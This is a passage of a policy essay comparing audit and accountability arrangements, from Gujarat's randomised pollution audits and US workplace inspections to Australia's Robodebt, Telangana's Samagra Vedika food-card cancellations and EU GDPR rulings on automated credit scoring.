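Gujarat's audit system had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly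 $480) for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the samples. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review, and industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that nobody followed them up.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the engineers found 59% of plants above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. A reading slightly under the limit passes without looking suspiciously low. Auditors also reported some plants as much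 dirtier than they were, probably because writing down a passing number was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

### Four changes at once

The trial covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not replace one who reported high readings.
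- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

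By the end of the second year, auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Overstatement | 29 points | 5 points |

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these same firms reported more violations at plants that had not hired them. This suggests that the new rules did more than attract more honest auditors.

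About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, reports the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine because the plants had a history of violations.

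The survey found no significant rise in the share of readings within the limit, because the plants that cleaned up had been far above it. The regulator's penalties probably explain why those plants responded. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, but in over 70% of cases when a plant emitted more than ten times the limit. An honest report was therefore dangerous mainly to the worst polluters. The researchers did not vary the penalties, so this explanation is an inference from the pattern, but it fits their view that plants clean up only when a truthful report would cost them more than cleaning up.

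The trial cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed. Duflo and colleagues think each change depended on the others. With higher fees alone, an auditor could return part of the fee to the plant in exchange for being hired. A few repeat measurements alone would not outweigh the value of a reputation for leniency. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors unable to afford the sampling. Only pay for accuracy has some separate evidence. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, although something else could have changed then too.

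About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not clearly change that, so a polluter could still avoid an honest auditor by not submitting a report. The trial lasted two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors they checked. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but the cost figure leaves out much of what plants spent on polluting less.

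Both halves of the sample had the same courts, pollution laws and regulator. Gujarat's auditors started telling the truth under a different arrangement for hiring, paying and checking them, without the state having to become better governed overall. The arrangement also needed a regulator that already punished the worst offenders. This is hard to reconcile with the view that only countries with strong institutions overall can check powerful technology, though it supports the narrower claim that somebody has to do the checking.

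### Random visits and informed ones

Alongside the audit trial in Gujarat, the same economists tested an alternative, which was to send the regulator's own inspectors more often (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

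Their explanation is that random visits went to the wrong plants. When officials chose where to go, they inspected half of the plants less than once a year and those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters. Inspecting 20 plants at random will find two of them on average. If officials can name 20 suspects and six of those are extreme polluters, inspecting the suspects will find all six. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The model behind that figure assumes that the regulator was trying to cut as much pollution as it could.

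The result is surprising if one thinks of officials' discretion mainly as an opportunity for bribes. Assigning auditors at random helped because it ended their dependence on the plant, but choosing inspections at random made no use of what officials knew. That knowledge was limited, however. The researchers describe the regulator's information on pollution as poor and estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits are one way to supply better information, which officials could use to decide where to send the next inspector.

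Gujarat adopted random assignment as state policy in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can choose, and plants pay a fixed price. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) later required random assignment nationwide in its Environment Audit Rules. The rules also forbid auditors to have a financial interest in the plants they audit or to audit their own earlier work. But they leave fees to later guidelines, and two clauses still refer to audits for which the company chooses the auditor, so the requirement may not cover every audit. The rule on monitoring auditors' performance does not specify repeat measurements. A national scheme with random assignment alone would be weaker than the one the researchers tested.

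### Safety inspections in the United States

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency inspected some randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar uninspected ones in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (2012). After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the uninspected firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales. Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

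The researchers counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, instead of using employers' injury logs. Inspectors often tell a firm to keep fuller records, so the logs can show more injuries after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. Anyone who compares reported AI errors before and after an audit will face the same problem.

Levine called the study a "gold standard" randomised trial. The Department of Labor reviewed the article and rated its evidence as only moderate. The agency had selected firms for inspection at random, but the researchers did not have the list from which it had drawn them. They had to build the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size, and it could have included firms that the agency had selected but not visited. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, so at least part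 of the effect is probably real.

The same researchers later studied a true lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to pick inspection targets from a list of the country's most hazardous workplaces. The study included 13,251 of these workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that those the lottery selected had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the inspection year and the next three. A difference that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time even if inspections did nothing. The comparison was also diluted, because OSHA never inspected a fifth of the selected workplaces and inspected about a quarter of the others within three years.

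In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. This is larger than the 3% estimate, but it covers a longer period and measures the effect of an actual inspection rather than selection for one. The 3% deserves more weight as a test of whether inspections work at all, because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance. Both effects are modest, and much smaller than the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat, where the starting point was much worse.

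Targeting also mattered in America, where Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict which workplace inspections would prevent the most injuries. They calculated that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces. If OSHA used such a model, the inspector would receive the AI recommendation, and the inspected firm would have reason to ask how well the model had been tested.

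### Who chooses the AI auditor

New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to commission their own bias audits, so the employer picks the auditor, as a textile mill in Gujarat once did. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), which covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, warns that a developer may pick auditors favourable to it and so give the public a false impression of the risks. It proposes that auditors not chosen by the developer should examine a model before its full release. This matches the first of the four changes in Gujarat but leaves open how to pay the auditors and who would check them.

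To find a design, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compares audit systems in other industries by how they choose their targets, who selects and pays the auditor, what access and legal protection the auditor has, what qualifications the auditor needs and what must happen after the audit. Every system it compares in which the audited party selects and pays an outside auditor also has a scheme for accrediting auditors. Accreditation is a sensible precaution, but Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and under the old rules they still falsely reported 29 of every 100 readings as compliant.

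*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits of the companies building the most capable models be subject to public registers of auditors' financial ties, limits on the other services auditors may sell to a client, and a waiting period for staff who move between auditor and audited company. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, already requires auditors to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Disclosure helps outsiders decide how far to believe a report, but if the audited company chooses next year's auditor, the current one still risks losing the work by writing a harsh report.

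*Frontier AI Auditing* also relies on reputation, on the grounds that an auditor's standing depends almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its work. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency could win an auditor business, because a plant that wanted a passing report would look for an auditor known for giving them. The comparison may be unfair to AI auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat, and they think auditors have better incentives in a market with few competitors. The market for testing advanced models may well be one. But they also observe that very concentrated audit markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable without a regulator's oversight.

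Random assignment would be harder to apply to those companies. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms doing roughly the same job at hundreds of similar plants. A general-purpose model needs testers with many kinds of expertise, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* lists auditors who lack the necessary capacity as a risk. Learning one company's systems can take months. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years at a time to clients that take a lot of work to understand. The company still would not choose its auditor, and the auditor would not have to relearn its systems for each audit.

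### What the auditor is allowed to see

Even an independent auditor needs access to be useful. India's 2025 rules allow a government-assigned environmental auditor to enter the premises, take samples and obtain the documents needed for the audit. Neither ProPublica's reporters, who examined COMPAS, nor the patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict obtained comparable access.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit. The engineers in Gujarat did not have to understand a mill's dyeing process to measure its waste water, and an auditor can count a sepsis model's misses from stored scores. But she needs to run the system herself to trace a fault or find out how a model would behave under new conditions.

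Audits are less reliable when the company knows the date in advance. Plant managers in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their pollution-control equipment just for that day. Similarly, a vendor that knows which patient records an auditor will use could tune its model to them. Auditors can address both problems by repeating some of the tests without warning, which for software means using records the vendor has never seen.

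### Measuring against a limit

A deeper difficulty is that many judgements about AI cannot be checked the way pollution can, by measuring it and comparing the result with a legal limit. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one of them is careless or lying. But the physicians who rated visits in Nairobi often disagreed about whether a treatment was wrong. Basing an auditor's pay on matching a second opinion of that kind would reward luck. COMPAS could also pass or fail an audit depending on how the auditor defined fairness.

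The Gujarat method fits better where a system predicts something that later happens or doesn't. A second team could run the same version of the sepsis model on the same patient records and expect to reproduce the first team's figures exactly. Repeating a measurement is easier here than at a factory, where emissions may change between visits. But the vendor has to keep the old version, and everyone has to agree beforehand on what counts as sepsis and how early a warning has to come.

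A regulator would also have to set a minimum accuracy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* makes the related point that audits give clearer results when their goals are precise or tied to an existing policy. But a threshold encourages the kind of reporting that the engineers uncovered in Gujarat. If hospitals could use a model only with an AUROC of at least 0.75, many reported scores would probably fall just above that, at 0.76 for example. The regulator could look for such a cluster before repeating any tests.

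Hospital software may be the most promising place to try this. The 731 hospitals with the second version of Epic's sepsis model are many sites doing similar work, so they resemble Gujarat's mills far more than a company developing a new general-purpose model does. Each hospital could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and an agency could assign a university team at random to test the model on local patients. A second team could repeat one test in five, or about 146. The agency would need the power to make a hospital change its alert threshold or switch the model off, because hospitals continued to use the original version after its faults were published.

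## Wrongful welfare decisions in Australia and Telangana

When a government runs a faulty system, someone else has to make it stop. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing welfare money. In Telangana, an Indian state of more than 30 million people, officials refused food entitlements to poor families because software had matched them to other people's cars, property or jobs. Australians could appeal to an independent tribunal and complain to an ombudsman. Families in Telangana could go to court, but the state cancelled their ration cards without notice and kept the software secret.

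### How income averaging created debts

Australian welfare recipients had to report what they earned each fortnight, because higher earnings reduced their benefits. From July 2015, Robodebt compared these reports with annual figures from the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided a person's employment income for the year by 26, treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight, and searched for fortnights in which they had reported less.

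Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She draws benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. In January she starts a job that pays A$1,000 a fortnight and stops claiming, and by the end of June she has earned A$13,000.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights on benefits | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| What the average implies | A$500 | A$500 |

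The software would count A$6,500 as income she had failed to report. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the department would claim back A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,600, although she owes nothing. The average is also too low for the months when she worked, but that doesn't cancel the error, because she received no benefit in those months.

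Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, but many recipients don't. An expert who reported on the method to the later Royal Commission writes in Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The method used no machine learning, and anyone who knew it could have found the fault by hand.

The department asked recipients to prove that the average was wrong, and demanded repayment if they could not. It went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might need payslips from a casual job she had left five years earlier. If she never answered the letter, she could end up with a debt without any official establishing what she had earned, which came close to an automated decision.

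### Rulings that the department ignored

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, wanted the scheme anyway. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official in Human Services intentionally misled Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

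Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. From 2016, some of its rulings questioned the legal basis for averaging. According to Bill Shorten in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, tribunal member Terry Carney made the first of five particularly forceful rulings on 8 March 2017. Carney held that recipients did not have to produce payslips to escape a debt, and that an average was not strong enough evidence that they owed one (The New Daily, 2023).

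The department could have stopped using the method or asked a higher body to overturn the rulings, but it did neither. Carney, who worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, said that the department usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake but never appealed a ruling that a robodebt had no legal basis. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the official in charge of the department's internal reviews admitted she had not read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme.

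When the government lost at the tribunal's first level, the ruling settled one person's debt and the public did not see it, whereas an appeal to the second level would have made the case public. The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission concluded the policy department had been "shielded from the adverse publicity" that would have followed. The government could give up a few debts and keep using the method, much as an American insurer can concede the few appeals it receives and keep denying care.

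Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before it stopped in November 2019. That was 32 months after Carney's first ruling. If the department had raised debts at a steady rate, about 60% of those people, or roughly 250,000, would have received theirs after the ruling. The true share may be higher because the scheme began as a small pilot.

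The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, also had a chance to stop the scheme. The department paused it in January 2017 after a public outcry, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official in the policy department intentionally misled the Ombudsman. According to the Royal Commission, she did not mention the 2014 advice at a meeting that January, and the Ombudsman later received the advice with a false explanation that the scheme had since changed. In April the Ombudsman, who had relied on the department for evidence, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it.

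### The court case and the repayments

A court case succeeded after the tribunal rulings had failed. Deanna Amato, a recipient represented by legal aid lawyers, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government conceded the case before trial, and in November the court declared the debt invalid. The government had known of similar rulings for three years, so it probably conceded because it faced a public judgment.

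The government then stopped raising debts from averages alone, cancelled earlier demands based on averaging, and promised to repay what it had collected. This covered every debt with the same fault, including those that people had not contested and that appeals therefore could not correct.

The money came back in stages:

| When | What people received |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Most of the refunds |
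| September 2022 | About A$112 million, calculated much like interest on the money they had repaid |
| October 2026 to March 2027 | Fixed payments from a further A$475 million |
| From mid-2028 | Individually assessed payments from the same A$475 million |

The department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Most of the A$1.2 billion often cited as the value of the first class action settlement was people's own money or debts the government could no longer collect. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes how the agency calculated the 2022 payments. Its *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the terms of the second settlement. The Federal Court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026, after the recipients' lawyers challenged the first.

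Recipients had to register for the second settlement, and about 125,000 did, so the average payment will be about A$3,800. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the sum it had tried to collect. Some people went without food because of the debts, and some took their own lives.

### The Royal Commission and later reforms

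The government that took office in May 2022 set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify. The commission heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been flawed from the start and that officials had used dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. According to a summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the tribunal, the Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the office that oversees government legal work had failed to hinder the scheme.

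When the Federal Court approved the first settlement in 2021, it found that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them to a court, a finding quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*. The tribunal had done its job, but nobody was required to act on what its rulings implied for other people.

Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address that gap. Under them, agencies would tell senior officials about important tribunal rulings, and the tribunal would publish first-level welfare decisions that matter for law or policy. Other recommendations would provide legal advice to ministers who approve new schemes and give public servants a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

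The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. A new Administrative Review Tribunal has replaced the old one, though its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) describes continuing difficulties with the transition. The recommendations on automation were more tentative. The government need only "consider" a legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them, so it could follow the recommendations without adopting either.

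Few officials have faced serious personal consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It referred neither for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence. Some of their key admissions cannot be used in a criminal trial.

### How Samagra Vedika links records

India's food security law entitles about two thirds of the population to subsidised grain. Telangana gives a food card to families below an income limit if they own no four-wheeled vehicle or business and no family member has a regular job. Officials used to check eligibility by visiting homes and examining documents. In 2016 the state introduced Samagra Vedika, a system by Posidex Technologies that the police had been the first to use. It combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each person.

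The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, found that the software's output was formally a recommendation, which an official could override by giving reasons and evidence. Refusing a family was easier than helping it, because only overriding the software required this extra work.

The databases have no reliable common number for each person, and clerks spell the same name and address in different ways. The software therefore uses entity resolution, a method for deciding which records belong to the same person. According to Amnesty International (2024), the program typically starts by cleaning the records and setting aside pairs that plainly do not match. It then scores how alike the records in each remaining pair are, apparently using names, addresses, birth dates, telephone numbers and fathers'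 names. Finally, it groups the records it classifies as belonging to one person.

Someone has to choose how high a score counts as a match. If the threshold is too strict, the software misses a car owner whose name the transport office spelled differently, and if it is too loose, the software wrongly lists a poor family as owning somebody else's car. Amnesty International argues that a state that buys such software to save money has a reason to prefer the second error, because finding more people ineligible justifies the purchase.

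Even a low rate of false matches can harm many families. Suppose 50,000 of a million families with food cards own a car. The software finds 90% of them, or 45,000, and wrongly links 1% of the other families to a car, which makes 9,500. More than one in six of the families it flags would then have no car. This happens because families without cars far outnumber those with them, and most sepsis alerts are false for the same reason, since most patients screened don't have sepsis.

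Poor records make false matches more likely. In *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme*, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India compared two databases of Telangana pensioners and found that pensioners' ages differed in 62% of cases, by up to 79 years. The auditor also found the telephone numbers of 436 public employees in the files of 8,927 pensioners. Staff had probably entered their own numbers to complete the forms. Software that relied heavily on matching telephone numbers could mistake these pensioners for government employees.

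### Bismillah Bee's food card

Telangana refused Bismillah Bee a food card because Samagra Vedika had wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. The state cancelled her original card in 2016, and she applied for a new one and waited for years. In 2021, when her husband was dying of cancer, she learned that officials had refused her application on the grounds that her family owned a car.

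With help from a local charity, Bee found the car's registration number and traced its real owner. Officials accepted that the software had made a mistake, but then refused her again, saying her family's income was too high. The investigation found that this was untrue. In January 2024 she was still waiting for a card, more than seven years after losing the first.

The card had let Bee and her husband buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram instead of about 40. If that was a monthly allowance, she lost up to 468 rupees a month, or about 39,000 rupees (roughly $470) over seven years. The state could repay that sum, but the money would not replace meals that the family missed while her husband was ill.

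Bee's case shows that being able to contest a decision is of little use if the reviewer does not want to be persuaded. She knew what the error was, had evidence of it, and got the officials to agree. In Australia, a tribunal outside the department would have decided whether she had proved the error.

### How many cancellations were wrong

Telangana cancelled about 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of these cancellations, because the state only began using it for food cards in 2016. The Caravan links the figure to a search that used Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, to find duplicate cards. Families were not told their cards had been cancelled, and some found out only when a shopkeeper refused them grain.

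S.Q. Masood, an activist, challenged the cancellations in 2020. The state's High Court dismissed his case the following year because the pandemic lockdown had ended. He appealed, and in April 2022 the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to check all the cancelled cards through field visits (*S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, 2022). The headline of Chowdhury's (2022) report, *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*, came from one of the judges' remarks.

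By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for a new check and decided 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471, or 7.5%. How many families wrongly lost their cards depends on what one assumes about the rest:

| Assumption | Families wrongly excluded |
|---|---|
| Only those approved by July 2022 | 15,471 |
| 7.5% of everyone who applied | About 37,000 |
| 7.5% of all 1.9 million cancelled cards | About 143,000 |

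The last figure may be too high, because families with a good claim were more likely to apply. Some families may also have become poor after rightly losing their cards. But the 7.5% may be too low. Officials who had trusted the software over Bee's evidence could have done the same in the new checks, and eligible families may have moved away, died or never heard that they could apply.

In Medicare Advantage, insurers reversed about 81% of the denials that people appealed. Telangana's much lower rate could mean that most cancellations were correct or that its reviewers were more reluctant to admit mistakes. To find out, an independent investigator would have to visit a random sample of the families who lost their cards, including those who never applied for a review.

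### What the auditors could see

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national auditor, had access to the government's databases, which journalists and families did not. It compared Telangana's food cards with farm and tax records and identified 58,225 households whose income was too high to qualify. Subsidies to these households cost 1.24 billion rupees over two years. The auditor also found people collecting rice in the names of the dead.

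These findings give some support to the state's defence of Samagra Vedika. A senior official, Jayesh Ranjan, told the journalists that the old system of personal checks depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. This is the argument that software can substitute for weak institutions, and the losses the system was meant to prevent were real. The state also says its departments tested the system on samples and found it very accurate, but neither the state nor the company has published data that would let anyone check this.

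The auditor's findings on food cards concern people who kept a card they should have lost. In its pension audit, the auditor notes that officials sent pensioners' details to Samagra Vedika for checking in 2019, but does not test whether the software matched them correctly. It recommends linking pension records to more databases. An auditor who counts only overpayments will tend to favour more matching, which will also exclude more eligible people unless someone looks for them.

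One small part of the pension audit shows why such a test is needed. The auditors interviewed 480 pensioners and judged 32 ineligible based on their answers. The government investigated and reported that 11 of those 32 were eligible according to their latest circumstances. If face-to-face interviews can be wrong or out of date that often, a match between two databases is a poor reason to stop someone's food without a visit.

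Outsiders could not examine the software. The state refused the journalists' request for the source code because the company had "rights over" it. Indian law allows officials to release trade secrets if the public interest is strong enough, but Amnesty International found that the officials had not considered this. Amnesty spent a year trying to audit the system another way. It planned to buy access to EntityMatch, the general product behind Samagra Vedika, and feed it invented records to see which ones it matched. Amnesty abandoned the test because the software cost too much.

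South First reports that Telangana used Samagra Vedika again to vet applications for new food cards. By April 2026 the state had 10.5 million cards, according to the Telangana Food and Civil Supplies Department (2026), but that total doesn't show how many went to families the state had wrongly excluded.

### Australia and Telangana compared

| | Australia | Telangana |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter before the department set a debt | None for many families |
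| Burden of proof | On the recipient | On the family |
| Who could inspect the system | The Ombudsman, whom officials misled, and later a Royal Commission | The national auditor, who looked for overpayments |
| Time until a remedy for everyone affected | About four years, from 2015 to 2019 | About six years, from 2016 to 2022, and then only a new check |
| Compensation | Refunds, then A$112 million and A$475 million | None in the Supreme Court's order |

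Despite Australia's stronger institutions, both governments put the burden of proof on poor people. They treated a calculation as true until the person disproved it, and asked for evidence that the government was better placed to collect. Australia differed in giving notice. Its letters gave people something to appeal against, and tribunal members were questioning the method within about a year. In Telangana, it took a public interest lawsuit to bring the cancellations before a judge.

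Correction took a fairly similar time in both places, though the comparison depends on the endpoint used. Australians waited about five years for most of the refunds, and some will wait until at least 2028, 13 years after the scheme began, for their full compensation. India's Supreme Court acted about six years after the software came into use, and its order covered every cancelled card. The governments differed more in how they carried out the correction. Australia's government cancelled the debts itself once it had conceded, while Telangana left it to families to apply and was still working through the applications three months after the court's order.

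Institutions may explain only part of this difference. Every robodebt that rested on averaging had the same fault, so a single legal finding could invalidate them all, and the department knew how much it had taken from whom. Samagra Vedika's false matches are separate mistakes, and many of the cancellations were probably correct. Even a willing government would have had to visit homes to tell wrongful cancellations from correct ones. Australia is also much richer, so it could better afford to repay people.

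Strong courts do not always rule in the citizen's favour. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority made parents repay a whole year's childcare allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. It chose some of the families it investigated using a risk-scoring model that, for a time, considered whether they had Dutch nationality. Parents appealed, but for years, until October 2019, the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that the law required full repayment, however harsh the result. A parliamentary inquiry criticised the courts as well as ministers and officials, the government resigned in January 2021, and recognised victims became entitled to at least €30,000. A right under European law to contest the risk score would have done little for these parents, because the same repayment rule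 applied however the authority had chosen their files.

### What strong institutions did

Australia's institutions did not prevent the harm. The government had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began, but officials withheld it. A tribunal ruled against averaging within about a year, and officials ignored the rulings. They also misled the Ombudsman who investigated the scheme. All three safeguards depended on the department's honesty or its willingness to apply a ruling to people who had not appealed.

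The same institutions did help to expose the scheme, end it and repay its victims. The threat of a Federal Court judgment made the government concede, the class action won people compensation beyond their refunds, and the Royal Commission obtained documents and testimony that the Ombudsman had not. The Royal Commission followed a change of government, and if the government had not changed, the scheme might have ended without anyone learning what officials had known.

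India's institutions include a press free enough to publish Bee's story, an auditor with access to the databases, and a Supreme Court that ordered a remedy for all the cancelled cards. But the affected families in Telangana lacked notice, an independent person to review their evidence, and an administration that carried out the court's order fully and quickly. These protections are narrower than the rule of law, and a state could provide them without first becoming as well governed as Australia.

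Robodebt shows that strong courts do not always prevent this kind of harm. Comparing it with Telangana cannot establish that strong courts are why Australians got their money back, because the two places also differ in wealth, in the kind of error and in what people lost. Both cases are known only because journalists, lawyers and courts exposed them. Where those are weakest, a similar system could be cutting off food or money without leaving any public record, so comparing known scandals probably understates how much institutions matter for exposing them.

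## The right to contest an automated decision in European law

Telangana cancelled families' food cards without telling them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and public bodies since 2018, is meant to prevent similar treatment. It lets people find out that a computer made a decision about them, get an explanation, put their case to a human and go to court.

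CK, a woman in Austria, tested these rights in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile operator had refused her a phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found through an automated assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

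### What she is entitled to know

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation that makes automated decisions about people to tell them so, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Under Article 15, a person can later ask for the same information and a copy of their data.

Article 22 prohibits an organisation from subjecting someone to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. Where the exception is contract or consent, she can still give her point of view, contest the result and demand that a human step in. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

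People can use these rights only if they know about them. The Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands did not know they could ask for human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). In the formula for errors left standing, this lack of awareness lowers the contest rate.

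### When a score counts as a decision

When a lender relies on a credit agency's score, each can say the other is responsible for the decision. After a lender refused a loan to OQ, a German woman, the credit agency SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to court.

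In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, which applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has serious effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and its effects were serious because a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

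The judges' main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation of the score. The bank could not give one either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

The ruling extends the definition of an automated decision to some automated recommendations. If a bank "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that produced the score has made an automated decision, even if an employee formally approves or refuses every loan. American pretrial scores would probably not count as automated decisions under this test, at least in the city where judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain.

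The court did not say how often people must depart from a score before it stops being decisive, and a percentage would be a poor test. If a score is right 97 times in 100, a careful reviewer will accept it about 97 times, and a reviewer who never opens the file could accept it about as often. A regulator has to find out whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to disagree.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A regulator can therefore act against a system that nobody has complained about. The ruling did not outlaw credit scores. It left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, though that court doubted that it did. PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it had calculated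 individual scores.

### An explanation she can use

Before the SCHUFA ruling, the Austrian data protection authority had already ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its logic to CK, and in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the law by failing to do so. The company had told her only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, it refused on the grounds that the company had already told her enough.

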